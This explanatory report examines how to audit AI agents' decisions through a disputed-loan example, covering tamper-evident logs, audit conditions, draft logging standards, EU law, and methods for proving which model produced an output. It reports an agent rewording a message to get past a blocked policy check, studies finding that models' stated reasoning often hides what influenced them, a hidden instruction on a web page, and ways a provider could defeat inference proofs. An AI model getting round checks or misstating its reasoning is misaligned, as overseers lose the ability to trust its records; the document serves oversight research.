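The prototypes have limits that matter more at a bank's scale. PunkGo handled only about 400 actions per second, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because the program reloaded all the earlier hashes each time it added an entry. In the Agent Flight Recorder, preparing an anchor made roughly one entry in a hundred take about 30 milliseconds, although a finished product could prepare anchors in the background. Figuera's figures leave out the time needed to send a receipt across the internet. Audita's analysis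 time roughly doubles with each additional possible cause, so a dispute involving dozens of agents could take too long to analyze.

The lender's larger expense would be organising outside help, such as finding witnesses, watching for late anchors and persuading brokers to sign receipts. An honest lender has some reason to pay for this. If it did offer 8.9 per cent and the applicant produces a forged offer at 6.9 per cent, an anchor from the day of the offer shows that the lender did not invent its figure after the dispute began. The anchor doesn't show that the lender sent her that figure, so the lender would still want a receipt from the assistant's side.

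## What must the record of an AI decision contain?

Suppose the lender anchored each batch of log entries on the day it made them, and independent witnesses signed the results. A judge can then be confident that nobody has altered the entry for the applicant's loan, which reads "Loan approved and paid, 20,000 euros". But the entry leaves out the rate, the version of the model that set it, and whether a loan officer agreed to the payment, so the judge can't use it to settle either denial.

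*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability means that someone can determine whether a system followed its rules and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the examination of that evidence.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal held the airline responsible without finding out why its chatbot gave the wrong answer. The claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability is therefore too strong for legal responsibility, but it is more convincing if the aim is to find out which part of a system failed.

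### Five conditions for an audit

In Nian and colleagues' scheme, an auditor's finding covers the action, its context, whether it followed a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the record was protected. Each of these five parts depends on a different condition.

| Condition | The auditor's question | How the lender's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows a query to a credit bureau but not the bureau's reply |
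| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It shows the final offer but not an earlier one that a pricing check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the system follow the rule? | It lacks the time of the loan officer's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the broker's agent but not the people and agents behind it |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | An administrator can edit it unnoticed |

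The first condition has two measures, because an action can appear in a log without enough detail to reconstruct it. Suppose the lender's system does five things that matter: it receives the application, queries the credit bureau, sets the rate, asks a loan officer for approval and pays out. To reconstruct each one, an auditor needs the time, the actor, the inputs and the result. If the log has an entry for all five but includes only the time and the actor, the auditor can list every action but can't tell what rate was set. The log's action coverage is 5/5, or 100 per cent, but its record fidelity is 2/4, or 50 per cent.

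Lifecycle coverage concerns the stages of a run, including retries, approvals and handovers. Nian and colleagues describe a policy check that blocks an agent's email. The agent then changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent behaved normally or reworded the message to get past the check. A similar retry could explain why one loan had two rates. The pricing model may first have produced 8.9 per cent, which a rule rejected, and the accounts software may have picked up the rejected figure.

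If the log contains no retry, either none happened or the system doesn't record them. Marking the start and end of every stage might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues treat it as an open problem. The size of a gap also matters. Two systems could each record nine stages out of ten, but the missing stage might contain one step in the first system and a thousand in the second.

One scale for log integrity has four levels. At level 0, people can change entries without detection. Level 1 is an append-only log, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which are meant to let a third party check the log without relying on the system that produced it. But a lender that signs its own log can still rewrite it, so it could reach level 3 and deceive an applicant. For disputes between lenders and applicants, the scale needs a further level for logs whose hashes an outsider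 has kept since the decision. Signing an old log is not enough, because the signature protects only against changes made after signing.

Nian and colleagues count a system as auditable if it meets a minimum score on each condition, but they give no guidance on where to set the minimums. A lender could therefore set minimums that its log already meets.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

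An auditor who checks a log against a rule such as "a loan officer must approve every loan before payout" can reach one of three conclusions: the lender followed the rule, the lender broke it, or the auditor can't tell from the log.

Let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide the rule. Here it contains the approval, the time of the approval, the time of the payout, and a loan number that links them. Let *S* be the steps whose entries could supply any of these fields, and let *R*(*s*) be the fields that the log preserves about step *s*. The rule is decidable only if every field in *F* appears in at least one *R*(*s*):

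*F* ⊆ ⋃ *R*(*s*), taken over all *s* in *S*

If one field is missing from every *R*(*s*), it is missing from their union too, so the condition fails and the rule is undecidable.

Suppose a lender must approve each loan before paying it out, and its log records the loan number, the amount, the payout time and "approved: yes", but not the approval time. One loan officer reads an application and approves it at 13:55, seven minutes before the payout. Another notices at 17:30 that a loan was paid out without approval and ticks the box to tidy up the file. Both loans produce the same kind of entry, so the lender couldn't show from its log that it followed the rule for any loan, however many entries the log held. If it had also recorded the approval times, it could check whether it followed the rule for every loan.

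Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and it nearly restates the definition of "decidable". It matters because engineers choose a log's fields long before they know what a dispute will be about, and they cannot go back and record a missing field for past events. Also, a lender that counts undecidable cases as compliant would report full compliance even if its log could not prove compliance in any case.

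The result covers only what can be determined from the log alone. Other evidence, such as the loan officer's emails, might show when she approved the loan. If a time is missing from the log, the order of entries can still show whether the approval came before the payout, provided the system added an entry for each to a hash chain as it happened.

Some rules could not be checked however many fields the lender recorded. Nian and colleagues restrict their analysis to rules that a program can check, which excludes "the loan officer must consider whether the applicant can afford the loan". A log can show that the officer had the file open for four minutes, but not whether she considered the applicant's ability to pay.

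### How far current agents meet the conditions

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three pieces of evidence. The first comes from Agent Audit, a program that looks for weaknesses in source code without running it. It reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. In 64 per cent of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model.

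This evidence about logs is indirect. The argument is that a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions, and that a system whose agents don't authenticate each other can't establish which one was responsible. That is plausible, but the count of findings is a rough guide. Only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When a later version scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the assistant's extensions are supposed to have wide privileges.

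Aegis is a program that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls before it runs, applies the operator's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or passes it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the full arguments, the output and the decision. In a test of 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was less than about 23 milliseconds for 99 per cent of calls. Few users would notice this delay, because a language model's reply may take from one to 30 seconds.

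Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). Its records usually identify the agent that made a call, but not the whole chain of people and agents behind it. Such a log would include the loan's rate and approval but could still leave out the applicant.

The third is about what investigators can recover if the logs are gone. The method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to slightly alter each agent's word choices. Someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, agent-level attribution accuracy was only 22 to 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for the other methods tested.

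This method could help the applicant if the offer passed through several agents and only the final text survived. But someone has to set it up before the agents write anything, and it can't recover a field that left no trace, such as an approval time, or repair an altered record.

The same group built all three tools and has not yet fully audited a working system. The evidence is enough to show that detailed recording is practical, but it is weaker on how badly commercial systems do this now, because the group examined only open-source projects.

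### The fields a loan decision needs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' logs. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The table compares the fields that would matter for the loan with what the format requires.

| Field | What it could settle | In Sharif's format |
|---|---|---|
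| Inputs, including the credit data | Whether the model priced the right application | Optional, as a hash |
| Model version | Which model set the rate | Optional |
| Prompt, settings and pricing rules | Whether somebody had changed the instructions | No separate field, but a recommended hash of the configuration |
| Tool calls and replies | What the credit bureau returned | Hashes required in each entry for a call or reply |
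| Retries and blocked attempts | Whether 8.9 per cent was an earlier, rejected figure | Separate entries, with no label for a retry |
| A person's approval | Whether a loan officer agreed to these terms before payout | No required field |
| Output | Which rate the model produced | Optional, as a hash |
| Timing | Whether the system made the entry before or after the action | Required |

The lender could follow the format exactly and still leave out the model, the inputs and the output, three of the most useful fields in a dispute about a rate. The format requires the version of the agent's software, but a company can switch an agent to a new language model without changing the version number.

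Sharif requires only a few fields so that companies can adopt the format gradually. That is reasonable for a general format, because an agent that books meeting rooms doesn't need records as detailed as a lender's. A lender or its regulator would have to make the optional fields compulsory for credit decisions.

The format also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, to protect privacy, so the lender must keep the offer in another system and link it to the log entry. If the lender loses the offer, the applicant can still check her own copy against the logged hash, as she could with a signed receipt, but the hash will match only if her copy is identical to the original, character for character.

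Some faults arise before the loan application arrives, so appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* adds identifiers for the datasets used to build a model and for the training run that produced it. If the pricing model learned from faulty data, these identifiers would help investigators find the other affected loans.

### Two drafts for agents' logs

The current version of Sharif's draft asks for two entries whenever a high-risk system moves money, one before the payment to record the decision to allow it and one after to record the result. This rule about timing is the most useful part of the draft. An earlier version let a system record everything afterwards, so a company could present its log as evidence of a check that had never stopped anything. If the lender's system followed the current rule, its log could show whether the authorisation came before the payout.

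For agents with a stronger form of identity, Sharif also prefers that a separate program write the log, because an agent that keeps its own records could leave things out. The draft goes too far in saying that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything. A recorder run by the lender is independent of the lender's agent but not of the lender.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) starts from actions that involve several organisations. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Her own agent, the booking agency's or the airline's could be at fault, and she needs evidence from all three to work out which one to ask for a refund.

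They propose four kinds of record, which for the loan would work like this:

1. An *interaction record* holds the applicant's request, such as "cheapest loan for a new roof, ten years".
2. A *delegation record* shows what her assistant permitted the broker's agent to do, and until when.
3. An *authorisation transition record* shows each change in permission, for example when she approves the final terms or withdraws her consent.
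4. An *action record* shows the application as it arrived at the lender, based on what the lender's system observed there and not on the agent's own report.

A shared identifier links the four, and together they would let a judge compare her request with the application and find where ten years became twelve. The authorisation records are a useful addition because a permission valid at 10:00 may no longer be valid at 10:10, and a log that holds only the latest permission can't show that change.

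Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent that records itself can't provide non-repudiation to a third party on its own. They therefore want a separate auditing service to sign the records and register them in an append-only log. Their design still fails if the operators of all the parts collude, or if a service refuses to record what happened at its end, for example if a lender makes an offer and keeps no record of it.

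The two drafts could be used together. Sharif's would supply a detailed format for one agent's session, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's would supply the links between organisations. Sharif's is closer to something an engineer could program, because the field names in the other draft are placeholders.

Neither Sharif's internet draft nor Kühlewind and Birkholz's is a standard. Internet drafts are works in progress and expire after six months at most. Sharif's is marked as intended for the standards track, but this doesn't mean the IETF has endorsed it. Kühlewind and Birkholz's is an individual submission.

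### A model's stated reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is weak evidence of why the model acted, even if the lender stores it and offers it as the explanation for the rate. The model produces it in the same way as the rest of its output, and nothing guarantees that it matches whatever determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. The reasoning did so in about 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek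 R1.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", without hints. Some models gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly for it each time. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

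The same model did very well on one test and badly on the other, so a good result on one kind of task is weak evidence of how it would explain a loan decision. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Suppose a lender's model raised an applicant's interest rate because of her postcode, but its stated reasoning mentioned only her income. Running the decision again with a different postcode and everything else unchanged would be a better test than reading that reasoning. If the rate falls, the postcode affected it. The lender can run this test only if the record contains the inputs, the model version and the settings.

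Stored reasoning can still give investigators a lead. If the assistant's reasoning mentions a web page that recommended payment insurance, investigators know where to look for the hidden instruction. Sharif's format allows only an optional hash of the reasoning, which can confirm that a particular text existed but not that it gives the real reason.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Several other EU rules would affect the lender's records or the applicant's access to them. None of the provisions below requires a tamper-evident log.

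| Provision | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 for credit systems |
| AI Act, Article 19 | The provider, which develops the system, keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer, which uses the system, monitors it and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
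| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026, with doubts |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person can ask for human intervention and contest certain fully automated decisions | May 2018 |
| Product Liability Directive | A defendant may have to disclose evidence or face a presumption that its product was defective | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

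Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs for traceability. They must cover events that help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the people who checked the results, only for remote biometric identification systems, not for credit systems. Read literally, it could let a lender comply with a log that its own staff can edit unnoticed.

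*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues in its abstract that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor handovers or oversight that nobody carried out. This is an ambitious interpretation of Article 12, which doesn't mention any of those things for credit systems. Recording more than ordinary logs do is still sound advice, because a dispute may well depend on whether the loan officer really reviewed the terms.

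The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a ten-year loan, and so is the 12 months that Sharif recommends for high-risk systems. The applicant noticed the problem after four months, but someone who noticed after seven might find the log gone. Financial firms keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires, so a bank may have to hold them for longer.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the first three of these duties from August 2026, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The delay affects credit assessment, among other uses, as National Law Review notes. Systems on the market before the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that leaves its pricing model unchanged could therefore avoid the logging duties for years. Sharif's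 draft still gives August 2026 as the start date and wrongly says that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards.

One of the missing standards may be ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. It covers logging by AI systems, but Sharif describes it as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

Article 86 was not postponed. The postponement for credit systems covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. However, the delayed parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the exemption for existing systems refers to the whole Act, so the lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The applicant would also have to say that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, which is harder to say of a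 rate two points too high than of a discriminatory refusal.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may be more useful to her now. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 gives her access to her data and, for such decisions, meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the person can understand, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. A lender that didn't record which version of its model it used would struggle to give that explanation honestly.

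The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. This would have helped people in the position of the Horizon subpostmasters, who couldn't inspect the system used to accuse them. The directive compensates injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, so the applicant could use it if her assistant had deleted her family photographs. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as an excessive interest rate.

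The disclosure duty also covers only evidence that the defendant has. A company that never logged its agent's actions has less to hand over than one that logged them all, which gives companies an incentive not to keep logs. The directive partly corrects this by letting courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

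Legal penalties give companies some reason to keep honest records even when those records are not tamper-evident. The AI Act allows fines for giving authorities incorrect information, but an authority has to discover that the information is wrong, which is harder when the log can be edited.

### Privacy and erasure

A log that could settle every question about the loan would contain the applicant's income, debts and conversations with her assistant. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and gives people a right to have data erased. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and mention redaction, encryption and selective recording, but they don't establish which of these would leave a record good enough for an audit.

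The right to erasure doesn't cover data that a company needs for a legal obligation or a legal claim, so the lender can keep the loan offer and the approval while a dispute remains possible. It has much less reason to keep what the borrower told her assistant about her family.

Hashes are the most common remedy in the drafts. Short, predictable data are easy to guess from a hash, although Sharif says that nobody can reverse one. Suppose a hash covers only the amount in steps of 100 euros up to 50,000, the rate in steps of 0.1 from 2 to 20 per cent, and a term of one to 15 years. An ordinary computer can hash all 500 × 181 × 15 = 1,357,500 combinations in seconds. Adding a random number before hashing solves this, as it does for entries in a Merkle tree. If the lender later erases the offer and the random number, the hash that remains in the log reveals practically nothing.

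When a company has to erase an entry, Sharif's format replaces it with a tombstone that keeps the entry's identifier, time and place in the chain. The tombstone doesn't match the hash in the next entry, so it also stores the original entry's hash, and anyone checking the chain accepts the break. A dishonest lender could replace the offer at 6.9 per cent with a tombstone and cite data protection. The applicant would see that an entry had been erased, but without her own copy she couldn't show what it said. Requiring her signed request for erasure before anyone accepts a tombstone would make this kind of fraud much harder.

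Kühlewind and Birkholz propose registering only a hash of a conversation in the shared log and keeping the text elsewhere. The registration still reveals that an interaction took place and when. The identifiers that link records across organisations reveal more, including who took part earlier and roughly how large the task was. The lender might use them to work out which comparison services the assistant had already consulted. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or replacing the chain of identifiers with an opaque reference when it leaves an organisation. Someone then has to keep the key to those references, or the judge can't reconnect the records either.

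The law may also change, because the wider package that included the AI Omnibus proposes amendments to the GDPR. These amendments were still under negotiation after the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

For the loan, a workable arrangement would have the lender keep the offer, the approval, the inputs and the model version for as long as the loan can be disputed. The applicant's conversation with her assistant could stay on her device, with only a randomised hash of it in the shared log. She would decide whether to reveal the conversation, but if she lost the device and had no backup, she would lose her best evidence of what she had asked for.

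## Can anyone prove which model produced an output?

Suppose the lender's log has every field a court might need, and the entry for the offer reads "6.9 per cent, pricing model 4.2". An anchor shows that the lender wrote this on the day of the offer, but not that model 4.2 produced the rate. The lender may have sent the application to an older model because the new one was busy, or an employee may have typed the figure.

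If the lender signed the offer, it probably has to honour 6.9 per cent whichever model set the rate. Knowing which model it was matters more for finding out why there are two rates and whether other customers have the same problem. It would also matter to the applicant if her assistant's operator had promised a leading model but secretly used a cheap one that misread a comparison table.

### Why a rerun is not a simple test

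One check is to give model 4.2 the same application again and see whether it returns 6.9. This usually works for a conventional pricing formula on unchanged software, but a language model is harder to rerun.

A language model writes one token at a time (here a word or part of a word, not an authorisation token). At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then usually picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Two honest runs can therefore give different replies. The lender can avoid this by recording the seed, a number that fixes the random choices, or by setting the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

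The model behind a name can also change without notice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists savings that a customer can't see, such as switching to a smaller model at busy times or storing the model's weights less precisely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions an accidental change, a bug at Anthropic that made its models' replies worse for weeks before anyone noticed. A log should include a hash of the weights and the software, because the name "model 4.2" may refer to different things in March and July.

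A model can give different outputs even when run with the same weights and seed. Computers round most results, so the order of a sum affects the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers around 10⁸ are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again. This means (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. A small rounding difference can reverse the order of two nearly equal logits and change which token is chosen. The rest of the reply may then change too, because the model computes each token from the ones before it.

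*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why a model can give different replies to the same prompt. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the GPU, the chip that runs most large models, adds numbers. The reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This is a better explanation than the one many engineers gave, that GPUs finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, because the same calculation on the same chip normally gives the same result.

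Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

### What repeatable output costs

Batch-invariant inference fixes this by making the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34 per cent for SGLang, a popular program for running language models, but still recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

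One customer's need for repeatable output can also slow down other customers' requests. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), the total speed of a server handling 11 requests together fell by 56 per cent when one of them needed repeatable output. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch instead of replacing the underlying calculations, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

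These modes are also less repeatable than their names suggest. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, by comparing logits bit by bit. On a Llama model, three of four configurations matched every time, but on a small Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every kind of test, including when the program processed the same prompt in pieces of a different size. Qin and colleagues' own engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but was slower than the ordinary modes.

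Their guarantee holds for a fixed model and setup. A court's expert who reruns the lender's model on a different GPU may get a different answer, so the lender also has to record the hardware and software.

An exact match is also weak evidence when the output is short. Suppose, for illustration, that models 4.1 and 4.2 set the same rate for 90 applications in 100. If model 4.2 returns 6.9 per cent again, that match is only about 1.1 times (1/0.9) as likely if 4.2 made the original offer as if 4.1 did. A mismatch would be more informative, provided the model gives repeatable output. A reply of several hundred tokens is much more distinctive than a single rate.

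### Signed responses

There are several other ways to connect an output to a model. They differ mainly in what the person checking needs and whom that person has to trust:

| Method | What the checker needs | Whom the checker has to trust | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | Request, reply and public key | The provider | Very small |
| Secure hardware | Attestation and the expected hashes | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | Suitable chips |
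| Cryptographic proof | Request, reply, proof and a commitment to the weights | Whoever says which model the commitment belongs to | Often tens of times the original computation |
| Recomputation | Weights, full prompt and sometimes the seed | Whoever reruns the model | About one more pass through the model |
| Statistical test | Many replies and a trusted copy of the model | The provider, not to treat test requests specially | Many extra requests |

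To produce a signed response, the company that runs the model signs a record containing the model's identifier, a hash of the request, the reply and the time. Anyone with the company's public key can check the signature. The record has to cover the request because otherwise someone could attach a genuine reply to a different question. Signing adds about as little overhead as the receipts in Figuera's system.

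Song objects that such a receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This is true, since a company that runs a cheap model can sign a receipt that names an expensive one. But if evidence of the switch emerges later, the company can't deny having made the claim. A signature also helps when the assistant's operator buys its model from another firm, because that firm's signature stops the operator from passing off a cheap model's reply as the firm's own.

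### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide evidence that doesn't rest on the lender's word alone. For the loan, it would work like this:

1. The chip runs the pricing software in a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read or change.
2. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it. The designers can include the model's weights in what it hashes.
3. The software creates a signing key inside the protected area. The chip signs an attestation that contains the hashes and the matching public key, using a key that the manufacturer installed.
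4. The software signs each offer. The applicant's side compares the attested hashes with the published ones for model 4.2, and then checks the offer's signature against the attested public key.

If everything matches, the offer came from a protected area that had loaded this software and these weights. The key in step 3 is essential because, without it, the lender could show the attestation of a machine that had loaded them and send offers from another machine.

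As Song points out, the customer now has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a page on a company website, NVIDIA does not intend its H100 chip to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious limit if the lender keeps the machine in its own building. The evidence would be stronger if a cloud company with no interest in the loan housed the machine.

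Secure hardware can also check the work of an ordinary GPU. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a way to do this for attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other. The checks were about 11 to 20 times faster than repeating the calculation inside the secure hardware. The checks accept errors of up to twice the largest seen in honest runs, so a change smaller than that could go undetected.

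### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof avoids trusting either the lender or a chip manufacturer about the calculation. The claim to prove is

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *y* is the reply, *F* is the model's procedure, *W* its weights, *x* the request and *r* the seed. The usual steps are:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to *W*, a short value that fixes the weights so that nobody can swap them later.
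2. It converts the model to exact integer arithmetic, because a proof needs a precisely defined result at every step.
3. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate results too.
4. It answers random mathematical challenges about whether those results follow from each other. It derives the challenges by hashing its own commitments, so it can't choose convenient ones. The answers form the proof.
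5. Anyone with the commitment, *x*, *r*, *y* and the proof can check the claim without having the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim, which matters to a lender that treats its pricing model as a trade secret.

These proofs have become much faster. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that an older system, zkLLM, would need about 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens, plus 23 days to prepare commitments. That estimate assumes separate work for each token. The method in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a whole sequence at once. For a model with 32 billion parameters, proving 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 US cents. Proving still took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts published proving times at about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token,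 so Solberg's result is at the fast end.

At that price, a hundred such proofs would cost $6.40, which is affordable for a loan of 20,000 euros. Other obstacles are bigger. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. The proof for 4,096 tokens takes up about 135 megabytes. The proofs also cover only the integer version of the model, whose top choice of token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. A lender would therefore have to use the integer version for real customers. If it used the ordinary version, it might be unable to prove an offer that the model really had produced.

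Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and needs only about 19 megabytes per request. Solberg, who has a competing system, reports that FlashProve checks one token by default, doesn't check random sampling, and accepts a truncated reply as complete. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule. The applicant would want that setting because a default proof might not cover the token that contains her rate.

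Proving only a random sample of the calculation also reduces the computation needed. If a share *σ* of the calculation is wrong and the checker samples *k* pieces, the chance of missing every wrong piece is (1 − *σ*)^*k*. With 20 samples, this chance is about one in a million if half of the calculation is wrong, but 82 per cent if only 1 per cent is wrong.

Song's system uses sampling so that the provider can keep its ordinary arithmetic and hide its weights. At the default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the tokens, without any guarantee of detection. Sampling is a reasonable defence against a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model, since that changes most of the calculation. It suits the loan example poorly, because a lender that wants to turn 6.9 into 8.9 can run the full calculation and then alter one token, which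 Song explicitly leaves out of scope. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies sampled proofs to models with up to 70 billion parameters, has a similar gap, since invalid computation can remain in the unchecked parts.

Any proof that includes random sampling also depends on who chose the seed. If the pricing model gives 8.9 per cent for one seed in 20, a lender that tries 60 seeds has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one. It could then truthfully prove that the model produced 8.9 per cent. To prevent this, Solberg derives the seed from a random number that the client supplies.

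### Recomputation with a tolerance

A cheaper approach is to rerun the model and accept small differences. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, requires the provider and the checker to use the same seed. The seed determines a random number *g*(*i*) for each possible token *i*. With logits *ℓ*(*i*) and temperature *T*, the model picks the token with the highest value of

*z*(*i*) = *ℓ*(*i*) + *T* · *g*(*i*).

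The checker feeds the request and the reply through its own copy of the model, works out which token it would have picked at each position, and measures how far the provider's token falls short:

score = *z*(checker's token) − *z*(provider's token)

For example, suppose *T* is 1. The word "ten" has a logit of 5.0 and a random number of 0.1, for a total of 5.1. The word "twelve" has a logit of 4.2 and a random number of 0.6, for a total of 4.8. The checker would pick "ten", so a reply with "ten" scores 0 and a reply with "twelve" scores 0.3. Rounding could easily explain a score of 0.001, but frequent scores of 0.3 would suggest a different model or different settings.

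The checker averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98 per cent of an honest provider's tokens matched the checker's exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect weights compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The provider does no extra work, and the checker can process a finished reply faster than a model can write one.

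Other methods compare the model's internal values, known as activations. In TOPLOC, published earlier in 2025, the provider saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer to compare later. The original version used a single threshold for all models, and Karvonen and colleagues say this missed small changes such as compressed weights. Their version, Activation-DiFR, instead saves a short random summary of the activations, and it detected 4-bit weights from two tokens.

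Activations can show that a text is consistent with the model, but not that the model wrote it. The lender could type "8.9 per cent" itself, run the text through model 4.2 and save genuine activations. Token-DiFR is better at detecting this, because the model would have produced 6.9 with the recorded seed. But one altered token may barely change an average over hundreds of tokens, so a judge should ask for the disputed token's score as well as the average.

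The amount of tolerance also matters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, honest differences were so large that attackers could hide changes among them. Similarly, when Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different GPUs, they could no longer reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one of their three models.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster check in which the provider commits to its activations in a Merkle tree and later reveals selected ones. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. In exchange for this speed, the method has to assume that different models have activations a checker can tell apart.

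A customer of a closed model usually has neither the weights nor the hidden instructions, so she can't do any of this herself. A regulator or a court's expert could, if the lender cooperates. The expert should compare the weights with a hash that the lender anchored before the dispute, because otherwise the lender could hand over whichever model supports its account.

### Statistical tests from outside

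Researchers can also test a service by sending it prompts and comparing its replies with those from a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests from 2025. Model Equality Testing checks whether the two sets of replies differ by more than chance. The other, a rank-based test, takes one reply per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the service's reply among them by probability. If both use the same model, every rank should be about equally common.

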